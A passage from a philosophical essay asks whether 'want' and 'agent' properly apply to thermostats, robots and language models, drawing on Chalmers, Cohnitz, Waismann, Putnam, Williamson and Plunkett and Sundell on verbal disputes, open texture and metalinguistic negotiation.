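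Chalmers would accept much of this, since he also thinks we should ask what roles we want a concept to play. "Want" may have to refer to different states in different roles. An engineer predicting a program's behaviour needs a word for stable, flexible pursuit of an outcome. An ethicist asking what people owe the program may need a word for something that involves feeling. If so, explication would replace "want" with two words, and we shouldn't expect the engineer's evidence to answer the ethicist's question.

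Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects to Chalmers's treatment of bedrock disputes. In one of Chalmers's examples, humans and Martians look at a table with two apples on it. The humans count two objects, while the Martians count three because they regard the two apples together as a further object. They might agree that there are two objects in the human sense and three in the Martian sense. But if each side has its own basic concept of existence, the humans may insist that the third object doesn't really exist, and neither side will have simpler words for continuing the discussion. Chalmers would count this as a substantive dispute. Cohnitz thinks the two sides are still talking past each other and can't discover this because neither can acquire the other's concept. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, whereas people can resolve a shallow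 one by distinguishing two senses of a word.

Cohnitz complains that philosophical disputes count as substantive too easily on Chalmers's view, because they usually involve basic concepts. The same might be true of disputes about whether a language model feels anything. Two people who can't state their disagreement in other words may share one concept of feeling and disagree about whether it applies to the model, or they may have two different concepts. Their failure to find other words isn't evidence for either possibility. Cohnitz accepts that his distinction can't settle such cases without further evidence, but doesn't say what that evidence would be.

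### Cases the word was not made for

People who find that their dispute is verbal can still ask which of them is using the word correctly. In one of Vermeulen's examples, a German speaker says John has bought a beamer, meaning a video projector, and an American denies it, because in English a beamer is a BMW. They don't disagree about what John bought, but the German speaker has made a mistake about English. Jacobs, who accused O'Gorman of doing "gross violence" to "wanting", seems to think O'Gorman made the same kind of mistake. Jacobs is right only if the established meaning of "want" in English already determines whether buttons can want things.

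The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt that usage settles such cases. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) explains that he argued in 1945 that most of our empirical concepts have an open texture, meaning that there could be cases where neither our past use of a word nor any other fact determines whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life in conditions where other cats would stay dead. We could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and nothing we have said about cats so far would make either answer wrong.

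Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it more precise by ruling that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture this way, because we can't foresee every case that a rule would have to cover. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the baby. Now that these can be two different women, it may be pointless to ask which of them is the real mother.

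"Want" seems to have a similar history, since machines can show some signs of wanting without the others that usually accompany them in people and animals. Shapiro and Roberts describe three ways speakers can respond when the assumptions behind a word fail. They can decide whether the word applies to the new cases, let it have several senses, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother".

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. If we don't know whether a language model has a stable internal state that represents what it is working towards, for example, we are missing a fact that more research might reveal. "Want" has an open texture only if we could know all such facts and still be unable to settle whether the model wants anything. Which goal a system has is a separate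 question, and the answer can be indeterminate even if everyone agrees that the system has one.

### A decision or a discovery

If our use of a word leaves a case open, we have to decide whether to extend the word to it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) thought that we are in this position with robots. *Robots* describes an imaginary community of robots that speak English and know nothing about their own workings. When one of them sees something red, an internal switch, "flip-flop 72", turns on, and the robot reports that the thing looks red. Centuries later, robot scientists discover the switch. Robot philosophers then argue about whether seeing red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on, using the same arguments that human philosophers use about sensations and the brain.

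Putnam also thought that we can't define a psychological state by behaviour alone. Someone who wants to answer a question correctly is disposed to do so only if she knows the answer and there is nothing she wants more, so an account of wanting has to mention knowing and other wants. But a robot could have internal states that are related to one another and to its behaviour in the same way, and one of them would then play the part of wanting. Putnam argued that whether such a robot is really conscious is for us to decide rather than discover. He favoured deciding that it is, since he thought it as silly to discriminate against robots for having hard bodies as against people for the colour of their skin.

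Chalmers would not accept that we can simply decide whether robots are conscious. If "conscious" is a bedrock word, there is a fact about whether the robots feel anything, and our decision could be wrong. Putnam's view is more plausible for "want", at least if wanting doesn't require feeling. On the dispositional theory, once we have described what a robot tends to do and the states that explain it, there may be nothing left to find out. Someone could still object that Putnam's decision would change the meaning of the word. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), for example, argues that only living creatures can literally have psychological states. On that view, even if a robot behaves just like a person, its behaviour doesn't have the same psychological significance.

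Some words have boundaries that scientists can discover, and "want" might be one of them. Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view in the 1970s. People used the word "water" long before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid would not be water, and would not have been water even in 1750, when nobody could have told the difference, because the word referred to whatever shared the underlying nature of the stuff in our rivers and lakes. If "want" works this way, it refers to whatever underlies the clear cases, such as a person's desire for tea. Scientists could then discover whether peas or language models want things, regardless of how we talk about them.

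Schroeder's theory of desire is of this kind, since he identifies desire with a form of reward-based learning. But the clear cases may have several underlying natures in common. If the relevant one is the dopamine system, no program wants anything. If it is learning from rewards by any mechanism, some programs may qualify during training. If it is feedback towards a goal, even a thermostat qualifies. A neuroscientist can explain how each of these works in Nora, but we still wouldn't know which of them "want" refers to.

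Shapiro and Roberts raise a similar difficulty about the whole approach. How we classify things depends on what we are doing. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has better reason to group them with oranges. It is also not obvious what makes a word refer to a natural kind. Waismann's own examples of open texture included gold, which most philosophers regard as a natural kind. He imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. And even when scientists find an important kind, speakers might not use the ordinary word to refer to it. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but still calls them fish.

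Timothy Williamson gives a different reason to think there is an answer. In *Vagueness* (1994), he argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall. One of his arguments is that denying this leads to a contradiction. Suppose "the thermostat wants warmth" is neither true nor false. If the thermostat wanted warmth, the sentence would be true, so the thermostat must not want warmth. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts the supposition.

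According to Williamson, we don't know where the boundary falls because the word's meaning depends on how all of us use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If we had spoken slightly differently, the boundary would have been in a slightly different place, so even someone who guessed correctly would have been right by luck. On this view, one particular improvement in Dennett's series of thermostats, perhaps the camera or a single extra fact about Winnipeg, produces the first device that wants something, and either McCarthy or Searle was right about the simple thermostat.

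Many people find such a hidden boundary incredible, though it is harder to say what is wrong with the argument for it. Chalmers points out that even if "tall" has a hidden boundary, two people who know a man's exact height and argue about whether he is tall are having a verbal dispute. The same is true of people who agree about what a thermostat does and how it works but disagree about whether it "wants" anything. Learning where the boundary lies would teach them something about the word "want", but nothing new about heating. The natural-kind view is different, because the discovery that peas and people share a mechanism would be new information even to someone who never used the word.

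### Arguing about how to use a word

The philosopher Knoll reports wide agreement on two conditions for a merely verbal dispute: the parties have no relevant disagreement about their subject, and they use some key expression differently. People who meet both conditions often misunderstand each other, but Jacobs kept objecting after he had worked out a sense in which he could accept O'Gorman's claim. Cohnitz writes, "You cannot talk past one another and know it." A St Andrews thesis, *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, similarly separates talking past each other from not really disagreeing, and argues that both deserve the name "verbal dispute".

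Jacobs and O'Gorman may have been engaged in what the American philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word in different senses to argue about which sense it should have. One of their examples, which comes from Peter Ludlow, is a dispute about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The parties may know exactly how fast he ran and still disagree about whether a horse can be an athlete. They can disagree without being confused, because calling someone an athlete expresses admiration and they differ over who should get it.

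One objection is that people who argue this way usually think they are discussing horses or buttons, not words. O'Gorman, for example, said it was "ontologically plausible" that technologies want things, which sounds like a claim about technology. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers need not know what kind of dispute they are having. That seems right in general, but it doesn't show that every verbal dispute is a negotiation. The evidence that Jacobs and O'Gorman were negotiating is unusually good, since both gave reasons for and against the word.

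Using "want" widely lets people predict and compare very different things in the same terms, which is one of the best reasons for doing so. From "It wants to reach the end of the level", we can predict more about what the CoinRun program will do than from pages of numbers, including that it will probably get past obstacles on the way. A wide use also keeps us from assuming, before anyone has looked, that only creatures like ourselves can have a capacity. Figdor and Levin give this reason for cells and plants, and Putnam gave a moral version of it for robots. If we refuse to apply the word to a machine solely because it is a machine, we may overlook a desire that matters.

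The best reason to use "want" narrowly is that listeners draw conclusions from the word that the speaker may not be able to justify. When they hear that a woman wants to leave, they infer that she would be unhappy to stay and that others have some reason to let her go. Neither inference is safe when the word is applied to a chess program. Midgley made the same complaint about "selfish", and readers may still draw such conclusions even if a text defines the word early on. A narrow use also keeps a distinction we need. If we say that buttons, wheat and people all want things, we will need another word for what Nora has and the button lacks, and that word could be stretched in the same way.

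O'Gorman's own reason for a wide use, that it helps us notice the power of things, is weaker. The Frailest Thing shows that we can describe this power by saying a device prompts or encourages our own wants. That description covers everything O'Gorman observes about guns without suggesting that the gun has a goal.

"Agent" is different because it has established wide uses. Chemists, programmers and the drafters of commercial statutes all apply it to things that want nothing, and few readers of a chemistry textbook take the word to imply intentions. A wide use also lets biologists study how bacteria and people direct their own movements without first settling whether bacteria have minds. For these purposes, restricting the word to people would cause more confusion than it prevents.

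The case for a narrow use is strongest where people are looking for someone to blame, as Malm was when he wrote about coal. A company might advertise its software as an agent and then, when something goes wrong, use the word to suggest that the software is responsible. Courts can reject that suggestion, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot, but most complaints never reach a court. A writer who calls a program an agent in such cases can avoid the problem by also naming the people who built it, chose to use it and could have stopped it.
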